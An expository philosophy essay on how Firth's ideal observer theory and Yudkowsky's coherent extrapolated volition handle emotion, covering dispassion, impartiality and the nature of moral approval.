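# The role of emotion in ideal observer theory and extrapolated volition

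## The ideal observer, extrapolated volition and the puzzle about feeling

Ideal observer theory is a view in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgements mean and what makes them true. It says that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong if the observer would disapprove. The ideal observer is a hypothetical judge who knows all the facts, takes nobody's side and is dispassionate. Adam Smith and David Hume used similar figures in the eighteenth century (Smith called his the impartial spectator), but later writers mostly discuss the version that the American philosopher Roderick Firth presented in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951).

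Extrapolated volition is a much newer idea that began as an answer to an engineering question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at, assuming someone knew how to give it an aim. His rough answer was that it should aim at what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish they were.

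Ideal observer theory and extrapolated volition both replace people's actual reactions with improved ones, so each needs an account of what happens to feeling in the process. Firth defines his observer as dispassionate, while Yudkowsky starts with ordinary people and everything they happen to want.

### Firth's observer

On Firth's analysis, as quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to say that x has some ethical property is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions. If the property is rightness and the reaction is approval, then "x is right" means that any ideal observer would approve of x. Firth calls this reaction the ethically significant reaction. Approval is the usual candidate, but it could also be a desire or a sense that the act is demanded.

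The word "any" keeps the meaning from depending on the speaker. If "stealing is wrong" meant "I disapprove of stealing", two people who argued about stealing would each be describing themselves, and both could be correct. Firth wanted an "absolutist" analysis, so his ideal observer is the same kind of judge no matter who appeals to one. As Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, "absolutist" means only that the analysis contains no terms whose meaning changes with the speaker.

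The analysis can be true even though no ideal observer exists, because it concerns what such an observer would approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* contrasts two formulas: something is good if John approves of it, and something is good if John would approve of it in such-and-such circumstances. The first requires John to exist and have an opinion, while the second requires only a fact about how he is disposed to react. Similarly, a lump of sugar that never leaves its packet is still soluble, because it would have dissolved in tea. An ideal observer theorist makes the same kind of claim about right acts, except that the judge is imaginary as well as the occasion. (If "any ideal observer would approve" were just a generalisation about beings that exist, it would be true of every act, since there are no ideal observers to be exceptions, and so would "any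 ideal observer would disapprove".) Some philosophers believe that God is an actual ideal observer, but Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, notes that most accounts treat the observer as hypothetical and leave open whether one exists.

What is this judge like? Firth gave the observer six traits:

- *Omniscient about non-ethical facts.* The observer knows who did what, why, and with what effects.
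- *Omnipercipient.* The observer can imagine every relevant fact, including what other people go through, with full vividness.
- *Disinterested.* The observer has no interest whose object is a particular person or thing as such.
- *Dispassionate.* In Firth's own sense, the observer has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such.
- *Consistent.* The observer does not approve of an act on one occasion and disapprove of the very same act on another.
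- *Otherwise normal.* In every other respect the observer is like an ordinary human being.

Other writers' lists differ. Taliaferro's summary of the usual traits, for example, includes an "affective awareness" of the points of view of everyone involved, which sounds like a kind of feeling. But the lists share a rationale. According to Jason Kawall (2013), theorists pick traits that would remove the flaws that commonly spoil ordinary people's moral reactions, such as false beliefs, missing information, bias in one's own favour and inconsistency. Firth's list follows this pattern closely. He considered giving the observer love and compassion as well, but decided against it. In a passage that Campbell reproduces, Firth grants that adding them would not be a logical mistake, but he suspects that whatever they contribute to good judging comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend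 to go with them, which the observer already has.

The sixth trait is important, though it looks like an afterthought, because it gives the observer a human psychology. The other traits then remove parts of that psychology, so how much feeling the observer has left depends mostly on how much the word "dispassionate" takes away.

The first trait covers only non-ethical facts because the theory would otherwise be circular. If the observer already knew that stealing is wrong, the theory would explain wrongness as what a being who knows what is wrong disapproves of. Any description that amounts to "an observer who always gets it right" has the same problem. Ben-Moshe argues that theories of this type in general must not define the ideal conditions in terms of people's getting the right results.

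This matters because the theory makes an act's rightness depend on the observer's attitude. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, explicitly says that acts are right *because* the observer would have a favourable attitude towards them. The observer is not an expert who is unusually good at spotting a rightness that acts have anyway.

A common objection is that nobody could find out what an ideal observer would think. Firth himself said that a plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God", and Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth idealised the observer so far that it is unclear how people could know its reactions or why they should be moved by them. Kawall replies to the worry about knowledge that people can predict a reaction without occupying the standpoint it comes from, just as zoologists can work out how a bat will behave without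 being able to echolocate. The theory is also an account of what makes a moral judgement correct, so it doesn't require people to deliberate by pretending to be omniscient. They can reach correct judgements by any method that works, such as talking to their friends.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with a story about two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, and the person he asks knows this.

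Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A, though he asked for it, would plainly not help him. He explains why in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier with box B. He will look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond in it all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which box that was. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. In ordinary life these explanations are nearly equivalent, but disappointment and happiness concern how Fred would feel, while the last explanation mentions only what he would choose. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he is pointing at box A. A powerful servant that attended only to Fred's decision, and not to his volition, would be like the genie in the stories, who grants wishes to the letter.

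In the box example, the real Fred and the better-informed Fred are so close that people just say "Fred wants box B", hardly noticing the step from one to the other. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code of one to look like. To answer it, one must imagine a Fred with years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that the present Fred does not know how to ask. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the two Freds "distance". Fred would readily agree with his volition if somebody explained it to him when the distance is short, but would find it incomprehensible when the distance is long.

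Coherent extrapolated volition, usually shortened to CEV, applies this treatment to everybody at once. In one line: it is what humanity would wish for under four improvements, in so far as the resulting wishes agree. The improvements are these:

- *If we knew more.* Correct people's mistakes of fact, as with the diamond.
- *If we thought faster.* Let people reach the conclusions they would reach with more time or more brainpower. (Yudkowsky's example is someone with an elaborate plan of ropes and sticks for getting a banana, who after another week's thought would see a simple one and prefer it.)
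- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Allow for the parts of themselves that people would change if they could.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* Develop people in one another's company, since nobody's character forms alone in a padded cell.

Agreement among different people's extrapolated wishes makes the volition "coherent". Where those wishes conflict or are unpredictable, the machine has less to act on.

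Firth's theory requires only that there be a fact about how an ideal observer would react, so nobody has to simulate one. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants a machine to carry out the extrapolation, at least approximately, starting from what it can learn about actual human minds, and then to act on the result. He is also asking a different question, namely what such a machine should do, and he can leave it to others to say what the word "right" means.

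### Three claims that do not fit together

The trouble with feeling arises on Firth's side. Consider three claims, using "passion" in the old sense that covers emotions and feelings generally:

1. The ideal observer has no passions.
2. Approving of something is a passion, or requires one.
3. The ideal observer's approval settles what is right.

Claims (1) and (2) imply that the observer never approves of anything. Together with (3), they imply that no act is right. If disapproval is also a passion, no act is wrong either. Someone who believes that nothing is right or wrong could accept all three claims without contradiction. But ideal observer theorists are trying to explain what rightness consists in, and they do not expect to conclude that no act is right.

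Claim (1) is not an unusual reading of "dispassionate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes Firth's observer as incapable of any emotion. It also reports the obvious objection that such an observer sounds "deeply indifferent". According to the entry, some critics find it hard to believe that anyone should trust this observer's moral judgements, let alone treat them as the definition of morality.

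The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) traces claim (2) through the eighteenth-century British philosophers who founded the tradition to which ideal observer theory belongs. For Hume, a special kind of pleasure causes or constitutes moral approval. For Smith, approval is the pleasant feeling of noticing that one's own sympathetic feelings match another person's. A theorist who borrows the spectator from Hume and Smith but removes its feelings also removes what they thought caused or constituted approval.

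Rejecting claim (3) would more or less mean abandoning the theory. The observer would then only detect rightness, and a detector doesn't have to feel anything, just as a smoke alarm doesn't have to be afraid of fire. But acts would be right or wrong independently of the observer's reaction, and the theory would no longer explain what their rightness consists in. It would also be odd for an observer without emotions to feature in a theory with one of the merits that Richard Brandt listed, in a passage Kawall quotes. Brandt, a contemporary of Firth's who held a similar view early in his career, wrote that the theory explains why feelings, especially sympathies, properly enter into moral reflection, and why philosophers have thought of moral experience as a union of cognition and emotion.

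That leaves the first two claims, and three main ways of giving one of them up.

One option is to read "dispassionate" narrowly. If the word rules out only emotions aimed at particular individuals as such, an observer who cannot hate Steve or dote on Mary might still be able to feel something about cruelty.

Another option is to deny that approval is a passion. Perhaps approval is a kind of judgement, or a desire or preference that one can have without feeling an emotion. The observer could then feel no emotion and still approve of things. Firth's template allows this, since it does not specify what the observer's reaction is.

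The remaining option is to let the observer have calm passions, Hume's phrase for feelings that cause little disturbance in the mind, though they may move us strongly. The observer would then lack only turbulent feelings. Francis Hutcheson, who taught Smith, had already distinguished a "general calm desire" for the happiness of others from particular passions such as love and compassion. This option differs from the narrow reading of "dispassionate", which excludes emotions because of what they are about, not how much they agitate. The narrow reading would exclude a quiet, settled grudge against one man, though it is calm, and would allow a fit of outrage at cruelty in general, though it is not.

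In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Nancy Rankin (2010) proposes the more drastic step of dropping dispassion from the list altogether. She argues against Jonathan Harrison's requirement that the being who produces the ideal moral reaction be dispassionate. She thinks the being has to be passionate, because passion supplies a motive for action and keeps ethical decisions within human reach.

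No theorist can say that the observer has just those feelings that it is right to have, because that brings back the circularity that the restriction to non-ethical facts was meant to avoid. The theorist has to describe the permitted feelings in some other way, by their objects, their calmness or their origin, and that description may still exclude feelings the observer needs.

Extrapolated volition avoids this puzzle. Fred wants the diamond before his volition is extrapolated. Learning where it is changes which box he wants, so knowledge never has to produce a desire in a being that had none. The four improvements also don't require people to stop feeling.

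Extrapolated volition has the opposite difficulty, because it starts with people who have all their feelings, including envy, old grudges and passing panics as well as affection and pity. Someone has to decide which of these to leave out of the extrapolation, or a very powerful machine may act on the grudges. More knowledge will not always remove the unwanted feelings, since a man who knows everything about his neighbour's good fortune may envy him more. To choose among feelings, Yudkowsky relies largely on the clause about the people we wish we were, and on a question posed early in the procedure: "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" Fred himself therefore sets the standard for keeping or discarding an emotion, and he may want to keep a grudge he is proud of.

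## What "dispassionate" and "disinterested" exclude

On the narrow reading of "dispassionate", the ideal observer could feel something about cruelty but have no special feelings about Steve or Mary. Whether that reading suits Firth's theory depends on why he wanted a dispassionate observer, which depends on how he drew up his list of traits.

### How Firth chose the traits

Firth took the ideal observer's traits from the way people already choose between moral judges. When people refuse to trust a judge, or rule themselves out, they usually have a reason, and nobody would have such a reason to reject the ideal observer. One reason is a weak imagination. In a passage Campbell quotes, Firth says we "sometimes disqualify ourselves as judges" because we cannot properly imagine some of the relevant facts, and that we think one person a better judge than another if she can imagine the facts better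 and is otherwise no worse. He mentions the suggestion that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they imagine strangers' joys and sorrows less vividly. He therefore includes omnipercipience among the traits.

The same method works for impartiality. Suppose Mary's brother quarrels with his landlord, and someone asks Mary which of them is right. She may know all the facts and easily imagine how both men feel, but she would probably suggest asking somebody else, because she wants her brother to win. Steve has no stake in the quarrel, but he is also a poor choice because he can't stand the landlord. An ideal observer must be free of both interests like Mary's and emotions like Steve's.

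Jonathan Harrison, in a 1971 discussion that Campbell quotes, suspected that people using this method put consistency and dispassion on the list only because they already approve of them, and would keep redefining the observer until it approved of whatever they approve of. He called this "rigging the election". *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* records a similar objection, that impartiality is itself a moral ideal, so a theory that starts from it cannot explain what moral ideals are.

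Campbell replies that a definition is circular only if the concept it defines appears in the definition, so using moral beliefs to choose which definition to try doesn't make it circular. This reply works best for Campbell himself, who wants to improve moral concepts rather than report what people already mean by them. Firth wanted to report what people mean, so he needs a further argument. He could point out that people often agree about judges while disagreeing about cases. Two neighbours who disagree about whether the landlord behaved badly can still agree that Mary is the wrong person to ask. Such agreement would be hard to explain if standards for judges were only a disguised way of getting the verdicts one likes.

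### Why not define impartiality by its verdicts?

A much simpler definition is that an impartial judge gives each side what it deserves. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he said that impartiality, as a duty of justice, means being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality).

Firth cannot use a definition like Mill's because the word "ought" would make his theory circular. Letting the observer know in advance which acts are right would also make it circular.

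Firth also refuses to define the ideal observer as someone who knows all the *relevant* facts, although this would be less extravagant than requiring the observer to know everything. On his view, as Campbell quotes it, to call a fact irrelevant to an act's rightness is to say that an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way without knowing it. Using "relevant" to define the ideal observer would therefore be circular. Brandt suggested avoiding the circle by starting with a person who is "disinterested, dispassionate but otherwise normal" and counting a fact as relevant if vivid awareness of it would change that person's reaction. Firth rejected the suggestion for other reasons, but even if it worked, it would require "disinterested" and "dispassionate" to have a meaning already.

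So Firth has to describe impartiality in terms of what the observer wants and feels. This keeps moral words out of the definition, but the definition then cannot guarantee good judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about Bernard Gert's definition, which also avoids moral words. Gert says that a person is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if it makes no difference to her actions in that respect which members of the group benefit or suffer. The entry notes that a serial killer who picks victims because they look like a certain celebrity may be perfectly impartial about their jobs and religions.

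### Two ways to read "dispassionate"

Firth's ideal observer, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is disinterested in the sense that it is "entirely lacking in particular interests", and dispassionate in the sense that it is "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all".

The word "particular" limits what disinterest excludes. In an example from the same entry, a father who has promised an heirloom to his son Phil considers tossing a coin between Phil and his brother Bill. The entry uses the example to show that an impartial procedure can be the wrong one. A disinterested observer cannot want Phil to have the heirloom just because he is Phil, but can want people to keep their promises and therefore oppose the coin toss.

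The wording about emotion has no such limit. Taken alone, it can be read broadly to mean that the observer may have general desires but no emotions at all. On the narrow reading, "dispassionate" has the same limit as "disinterested".

The narrow reading fits the rest of the theory better. On the wide reading, the observer is incapable of any emotion, so adding compassion would seem to be a logical mistake unless compassion is not an emotion. Firth said it was not a logical mistake. The wide reading also goes further than Firth's method justifies. People would excuse a juror whose sister was the victim, but they wouldn't excuse one for disliking cruelty. They might excuse a juror who was too upset to think, but their objection would be to the strength of the feeling. This suggests that Firth's theory needs the narrow sense, though it doesn't prove that he always had that sense in mind.

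### Why disinterest is not enough

Disinterest may seem sufficient without dispassion. Steve can't stand the landlord, so he presumably wants him to lose. Without that desire, Steve's dislike might seem harmless.

However, an emotion involves more than a desire, and the rest of it can still affect a judgement. Campbell quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall on this difference. If Mary cares about her brother and he is miserable, she will tend to be sad for him. If she only desired his welfare, his misery would explain her disappointment or frustration, but not her sadness for him. Or suppose someone asks a widow whether her late husband treated his business partner fairly. She may want nothing more for him and have nothing to gain, but her grief may still make his conduct look better to her than it was.

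In Firth's theory, the ideal observer's reaction is what makes an act right or wrong, so if grief could sway that reaction, it could change which acts are right. This is a more serious problem than in most theories of ethics, where grief would only make the observer's reaction less reliable evidence of which acts are right.

A dispassionate observer still needs to be disinterested. A man may want his shares to go up without feeling much about it, but he would be a bad judge of a law that would raise their price.

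### Applying the test

The phrase "a particular individual as such" gives a fairly exact test of which feelings an ideal observer can have. The observer cannot have a feeling if describing what it is about requires a proper name, or a word like "I", "my" or "this", whose reference depends on who is speaking or what they are pointing at. The observer may have the feeling if general words are enough.

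The test helps make Firth's theory absolutist. Two observers who each loved themselves would approve of different things whenever their interests conflicted, so there would be nothing in such a case that every ideal observer would approve of. Two observers with only general feelings would at least not disagree for that reason.

Here is how the test sorts some feelings:

| Feeling | What it is about | May the observer have it? |
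|---|---|---|
| Jealousy | That she prefers him to *me* | No |
| Self-love | *My* own good | No |
| A parent's love | *This* child | No |
| Grief for a friend | The death of *Anna* | No |
| Anger at any act of cruelty | Cruelty, whoever commits it | Yes |
| Compassion for all who suffer | Suffering, whoever undergoes it | Yes |
| Malice toward everyone | That everyone should suffer | Yes |

A parent loves a particular child, even if the parent can describe that child without using a name, as a seven-year-old who tells long jokes and is afraid of dogs. If another child fitted the description just as well, however many details one added, the parent would not regard the new child as a replacement. Grief for a friend is similar. The observer may be sorry that death ends friendships, but cannot mourn Anna in the way her friends do.

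Anger at cruelty needs more care, because people encounter cruelty only in particular acts. An observer who considers a case in which Steve kicks a dog may be angry with Steve. We can test whether that anger has a particular individual as its object by replacing Steve with Tom. If the observer would have been just as angry with Tom for kicking the dog in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, then the anger is about cruelty, and Steve only prompted it. If the observer would have been less angry with Tom, then some of the anger was about Steve as such.

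Sympathy can pass the same test. Smith describes the pangs of a mother who hears her sick baby moaning and knows that it cannot say what it feels. A spectator who imagines being in her place and feels some of her distress would do so for any mother in that situation. This partly answers Harrison's 1956 objection. According to Campbell, Harrison disagreed with Firth about dispassion because in Smith's theory sympathy stirs up passion in the spectator. (Rankin, by contrast, presents Harrison as requiring the judge to be dispassionate.) On the narrow reading, Firth's observer can have the passions that sympathy stirs up, as long as they don't depend on who first felt them.

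### Can an observer who loves nobody approve of love?

Excluding parental love seems a serious drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would find it eccentric, if not monstrous, for a parent to regard her child as merely one among millions, and the ideal observer regards every child that way.

But the test limits only what the observer feels, so the observer can still approve of partiality in others. Unlike "I want my child to do well", the wish "I want parents to love their own children" singles out nobody in particular, because "their own" refers back to "parents" and "I" only identifies who has the wish. An observer with no child to love can therefore favour a world in which parents love their children more than other people's. Brad Hooker, whom the entry discusses, makes a similar point about rules. A rule that parents must look after their own children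 requires partiality, but someone can still apply it impartially to all parents.

Philosophers who defend partiality may reply that an observer who has never loved anyone could not appreciate what is good about partiality. Firth can answer that the observer is omnipercipient, and so imagines a parent's love with full vividness. But then his list of traits requires an observer who knows exactly what that love is like without being able to feel it. People can do something similar with pain, so this isn't obviously impossible, but it isn't quite clear what such knowledge would involve.

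### Feelings that should fail the test but don't

The test also has the opposite fault of letting in feelings that most people would want to keep out. Hostility to foreigners fails it, because a foreigner is somebody who is not from *my* country. But contempt for weak people and disgust at disfigured faces both pass, because neither refers to a particular individual and someone could feel them consistently, whoever the weak or disfigured people were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an elitist who thinks that powerful people have many rights that ordinary people lack, and who expects anyone judging correctly to agree. The elitist's view is general in form, but it doesn't treat people as equally important.

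Knowing all the facts would rid Firth's observer of some of these prejudices. A man who despises the poor because he thinks they are lazy might stop if he knew how hard they worked. But not every prejudice rests on a false belief. A man who is simply disgusted by disfigured faces may remain so however much he learns.

The extreme case is an observer who wants every human being, including himself, to be miserable. He is disinterested and dispassionate on the narrow reading, though he would not be disinterested if he exempted himself. He also knows all the non-ethical facts and can be consistent. Being omnipercipient doesn't improve him, since, as Campbell points out, a vivid imagination might only show a vindictive observer how to hurt people more effectively. Richard Henson had seen the difficulty by 1956. In a passage Campbell quotes, Henson says he can see no reason to suppose that an observer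 like Firth's would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy.

Even if a malicious ideal observer is possible, cruelty isn't right, because Firth's formula makes an act right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and kinder ones would not approve of cruelty. They would approve of relieving pain, but the malicious one would not, so relieving pain isn't right either. The possibility of one malicious observer is therefore enough to bring back the original puzzle's conclusion that no act is right or wrong, at least for acts that affect people's happiness.

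### What "otherwise normal" has to mean

Only the last of Firth's six traits, that the observer is otherwise normal, could still exclude the malicious observer. Whether it does depends on what "normal" means.

If it means only "human", it does not help, because some human beings enjoy other people's misery in general and, as Campbell points out, some psychopaths are neither pleased nor pained by what happens to others. They would all qualify once they had the other five traits.

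"Normal" could instead mean "statistically normal". Most people are not sadists, so sadists would no longer qualify. Campbell objects that what is statistically normal can change. If an accident killed everyone except sadists and psychopaths, they would become normal, and cruelty might become right simply because the kinder people had died.

A theorist can prevent this by fixing "normal" to mean what is normal among human beings as they actually are now, which philosophers call rigidifying the term. The accident would then make no difference, because the standard would still come from people alive today. Campbell thinks some contingency remains, and he quotes David Lewis, who admitted that it disturbed him in his own theory of value. People might have valued "seasickness and petty sleaze". If they had, and had used their own dispositions to fix the meaning of "value" in the same way, they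 would have spoken truly when they called seasickness a value. Campbell doesn't regard this as fatal, and Lewis kept his theory despite it.

Rigidifying also has the drawback of keeping whatever is common, good or bad. If most people now feel some disgust at disfigured faces, the observer feels it too. Normal people also differ from one another, since some are more moved by suffering and others by injustice, and this could produce ideal observers who disagree. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* reports that theorists are divided about this. Thomas Carson's version of the theory allows ideal observers to disagree, while Taliaferro sees no reason to expect that they would. Firth needs them to agree, at least about the acts he wants to call right or wrong.

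"Normal" can also mean "healthy", as when a doctor says that someone's reflexes are normal. This would exclude the sadist, and perhaps some common prejudices too, if emotions can be defective in the way a heart can and the sadist's are. The theorist must then say what is wrong with them. If the sadist's fault is that he enjoys what he ought not to enjoy, the definition uses the word "ought", which it was supposed to avoid. If he lacks some feeling that healthy people have, such as concern for others, the theorist might as well add that feeling to the list of the observer's traits. Campbell does this. He thinks that anyone who appeals to normal people must believe that sadists lack something important in normal psychology, and that the real question is what they lack. He drops the "otherwise human" clause and names the missing trait as concern for the welfare of all conscious creatures. Kawall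 considers an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient, which would also exclude malice, though he grants that this requires an independent account of the virtues.

Firth cannot delete the clause, however, because none of the other five traits makes the observer care about anything. An observer with only those five traits might be indifferent to everything and still satisfy the definition of "dispassionate".

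The narrow reading solves part of the puzzle. On this reading, Firth's observer has to lack only passions about particular individuals, so it can still approve of things even if approval is a passion. But the reading only allows the observer to have general feelings, without ensuring that it has any. Firth has to assume that a normal human being who lost every attachment to particular people would still care about people in general, and his definitions of "disinterested" and "dispassionate" give no reason to think so.

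## What kind of reaction counts as approval

Firth leaves open whether the ethically significant reaction is an emotion, a desire or an experience of the act as demanded. Most writers say "approval", which is not much more specific, since it can mean anything from warm admiration to ticking a box on a form. If some kinds of approval are not passions, there is no puzzle about how a dispassionate judge can approve of something.

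Any reaction that counts as approval must be one that a dispassionate observer can have and that the theorist can describe without moral words.

### Believing that the act is right

A judge can believe that an act is wrong without being upset about it, so an observer with no emotions could have moral beliefs. As Koons (2003) notes in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, people can also criticise a belief as irrational more easily than an emotion or a desire, which makes belief look like a safer foundation for morality.

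But the definition is then circular. Suppose that an act is right if any ideal observer would believe that it is right. If we replace "right" in the observer's belief with its definition, the observer believes that any ideal observer would believe that the act is right. The word "right" is still there, however often we replace it, so we still don't know what the belief is about.

Beliefs about other things don't help. The observer might believe that an act will cause pain, but we can't conclude from this that the act is wrong unless we assume that causing pain is wrong. Campbell points out that the theorist can't assume such a principle, because the observer's reactions are meant to determine what is valuable.

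Circular definitions are sometimes harmless. Philosophers often say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. "Red" appears on both sides of this definition, but anyone who knows what it is for things to look red can use it to decide when to call them red. Campbell accepts this for colours, but he thinks a theorist who wants to explain what moral value is cannot defend a circular definition in this way. Neither can Firth, who wants to analyse what moral statements mean.

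### Moral feelings

In a 1944 paper, which the Aristotelian Society reprinted in *Methods in Ethics* (2015), C. D. Broad described the view that the reaction is a feeling. On this view, we are liable to have a distinctive experience when we contemplate certain acts. Broad calls its favourable form a moral pro-feeling and its unfavourable form a moral anti-feeling. The experience might be an emotion, or it might be more like a sensation of taste or smell. On one version that Broad takes seriously, to call an act right is to say that any normal person who contemplated it in a normal state would have the pro-feeling. The person has to be in a normal state because rage or jealousy might suppress or reverse the feeling. This version is quite close to Firth's theory, with normal people in place of ideal observers.

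These feelings may be impossible to describe without moral words. Broad (1946), in *Some of the Main Problems of Ethics*, gives remorse as an example of a moral emotion. Suppose Steve has lied to his sister. He feels remorse only if he feels bad because he believes he acted wrongly. Fear of what she will do to him, or embarrassment that she found out, is not remorse. If remorse always includes the belief that one acted wrongly, then using remorse to define wrongness is circular.

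Broad also asks whether the moral emotion is unique or just a combination of emotions like fear, love and hope, which people also have when nothing moral is at stake. His question suggests a way out of the problem. If the moral emotion is a combination, the theorist can list the emotions that make it up. A unique emotion can't be defined, but the theorist may be able to point to it, as one might point to the taste of coffee when talking to someone who has drunk some.

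The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edvard Westermarck listed the ingredients of moral approval, which Brand Blanshard sets out in *Subjectivism*, a chapter from his Gifford Lectures. Westermarck begins with "retributive" emotions, which respond to an injury or a benefit. Some are hostile feelings towards a cause of pain, and others are kindly feelings towards a cause of pleasure. These emotions are not yet moral. If someone pulls Steve out of a river, Steve may be grateful without morally approving of anything. But if he watches one stranger rescue another and feels a glow of appreciation, that feeling is moral approval.

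According to Westermarck, moral emotions differ from other retributive emotions in being disinterested and apparently impartial. Steve can check whether his gratitude includes any moral approval by imagining that the rescuer had saved a stranger instead of him, and asking whether he would still have felt the same way. (The impartiality is only "apparent" because people can sincerely think they are being impartial when they aren't. An ideal observer would have to be impartial in fact.)

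So the idea of a disinterested emotion is not contradictory, and an observer who is dispassionate in the narrow sense can have one. Westermarck also describes these emotions without moral words, using only "pleasure", "pain", "kindly", "hostile" and a test in which people swap places.

Westermarck thought that when people who understand their own moral judgements call an act wrong, they are only reporting their own tendency to disapprove of it. He was therefore not an ideal observer theorist, but such a theorist can still apply his account of disapproval to an ideal observer. Westermarck also held that retributive emotions always respond to pleasure or pain that we feel ourselves, and that other people's suffering can make us indignant because we sympathise with them. If he was right, an observer who never shared anyone's pain would never disapprove of cruelty.

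### Blanshard's objections

Blanshard thinks Westermarck gives up his case by bringing in impartiality. Suppose a careless driver rams Blanshard's car and drives off. Blanshard's anger is moral only insofar as he would have felt it whoever owned the car. But he writes that impartiality "belongs to intelligence, not to feeling." He thinks being impartial means applying a principle, which requires distinguishing the features of a case that matter from those that don't, and emotions can't do that.

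This objection has some force against Westermarck, who wanted emotion to supply almost everything distinctive about a moral judgement. It is weaker against Firth, whose observer also has plenty of intelligence. A feeling can be impartial without involving a grasp of any principle, as long as it would stay the same if the people concerned changed places. The observer's knowledge and lack of favourites could ensure this, and Blanshard himself grants that emotions adjust when we use our intelligence.

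Another of his objections is harder to answer. Most people think it is right to pay a debt or to refrain from robbing somebody, but Westermarck admits that such acts arouse no emotion of approval. If "right" means "such that any ideal observer would feel approval", then either an ideal observer would feel approval whenever somebody pays a debt, or paying a debt isn't right.

Westermarck's solution was to define a right act as one that does not arouse disapproval. But if an ideal observer theorist adopts this definition and the observer is incapable of emotion, the observer disapproves of nothing, so every act is right. This is little better than the original puzzle, in which no act was right. Westermarck also says that in calling an act right we mean that *not* doing it would arouse disapproval. Blanshard replies that someone who thinks Chamberlain was right at Munich need not think every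 other course would have been wrong, since several courses may be equally right.

Blanshard also argues that Westermarck reverses cause and effect. A heavy drinker may see that he ought not to go back to the bar, know that he will go anyway, and feel no indignation with himself. If he does get angry, Blanshard says, it is because he sees that he ought to stop. Firth can accept that the drinker may believe the act is wrong without feeling anything, because in his theory the observer's reaction is what makes it wrong. Blanshard's explanation of the anger would be a problem for Firth if it applied to the observer too, because the observer's anger would then depend on a belief about what is wrong.

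There is some evidence that anger can come before the belief that an act is wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that flashes of feeling cause most moral judgements and that people find reasons afterwards. In some of his studies, people condemned incest between siblings in a story where nobody was harmed, and according to Haidt they could not say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his work and questions whether they really had no reasons, since some called the act unnatural and others may have sensed the emotional risks without being able to describe them. But a theorist who wants to avoid the circle needs only the weaker claim that people can disapprove of an act before they believe it is wrong.

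### Wanting it done

If the reaction is a desire, approval doesn't require a warm feeling. Mary can want people to pay their debts without feeling much when they do. An observer incapable of emotion might still want this, if wanting is not itself an emotion. The desire is also easy to describe without moral words, as a desire that Steve pay back the forty pounds he owes.

Firth's observer is otherwise normal, and normal people want all sorts of things, so it is hard to say which desires count. Campbell imagines an observer who wants everyone to raise their left arm briefly at 4.23 p.m. on a Tuesday, but nobody would conclude that we have a duty to do it. The theorist could say that only moral desires count, but that would put a moral word back into the definition.

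Campbell solves this by changing the observer. He gives it the simplest psychology that a well-informed, rational and benevolent being could have, so it has no whims about arms. All its desires come from concern for welfare, so he sees no need to single out some of them as the ones that count. He counts every attitude that does not aim at truth. An attitude aims at truth, in his sense, if the only standard for having it correctly is that its content is true. This excludes belief but includes desire, hope, love and fear. Fear may be partly answerable to the truth, but fearing a harmless puppy is also a mistake because puppies aren't worth fearing.

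Campbell even counts sadness that isn't about anything. Suppose a friend of outstanding moral character becomes overwhelmingly sad while thinking about a massacre. Her sadness may have no object, but the massacre caused it, and Campbell thinks this makes the sadness relevant to how we should judge the massacre.

Counting so many attitudes makes it harder to define particular moral words. The observer may wish that Steve would do something to benefit everyone in the world, but if Steve can't do it, it isn't what he ought to do. So "what the observer wishes" cannot be the definition of "right action". Campbell would rather revise moral language to fit the observer's attitudes than ignore the attitudes that don't match existing words. But his proposal works only because he has made the observer benevolent and removed almost everything else from its character. If every desire of Firth's observer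 counted, its taste in music would affect which acts are right.

### Experiencing a demand

Sometimes a situation seems to call for something. When Mary sees a toddler fall into a pond, it may strike her that she has to go in after him, before she notices wanting anything or being upset. The ideal observer's reaction could be a felt demand of this kind. It would be "dispassionate" in the narrow sense if any other toddler in the pond would have seemed to call for rescue just as much. If the observer can have no emotions at all, it could react this way only if a felt demand isn't an emotion, and it isn't obvious whether it is one.

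"Demanded" may also be an implicitly moral word. If rescuing the child seems *obligatory* to Mary, describing her experience requires the concept of obligation. And if she is noticing a demand that exists whether or not anyone experiences it, an observer who had the same experience would only be detecting what is right.

Broad's 1944 paper draws a comparison with colour. He thinks that most people, when they look at a piece of gold, suppose that the yellow they see is spread over its surface even in the dark. On another account, calling the gold yellow means only that it would look yellow to normal people in white light. Firth needs the demand to be like yellow on the second account. He could then pick out the experience by what it is like to have it, without assuming that the observer is seeing a demand that exists in the situation.

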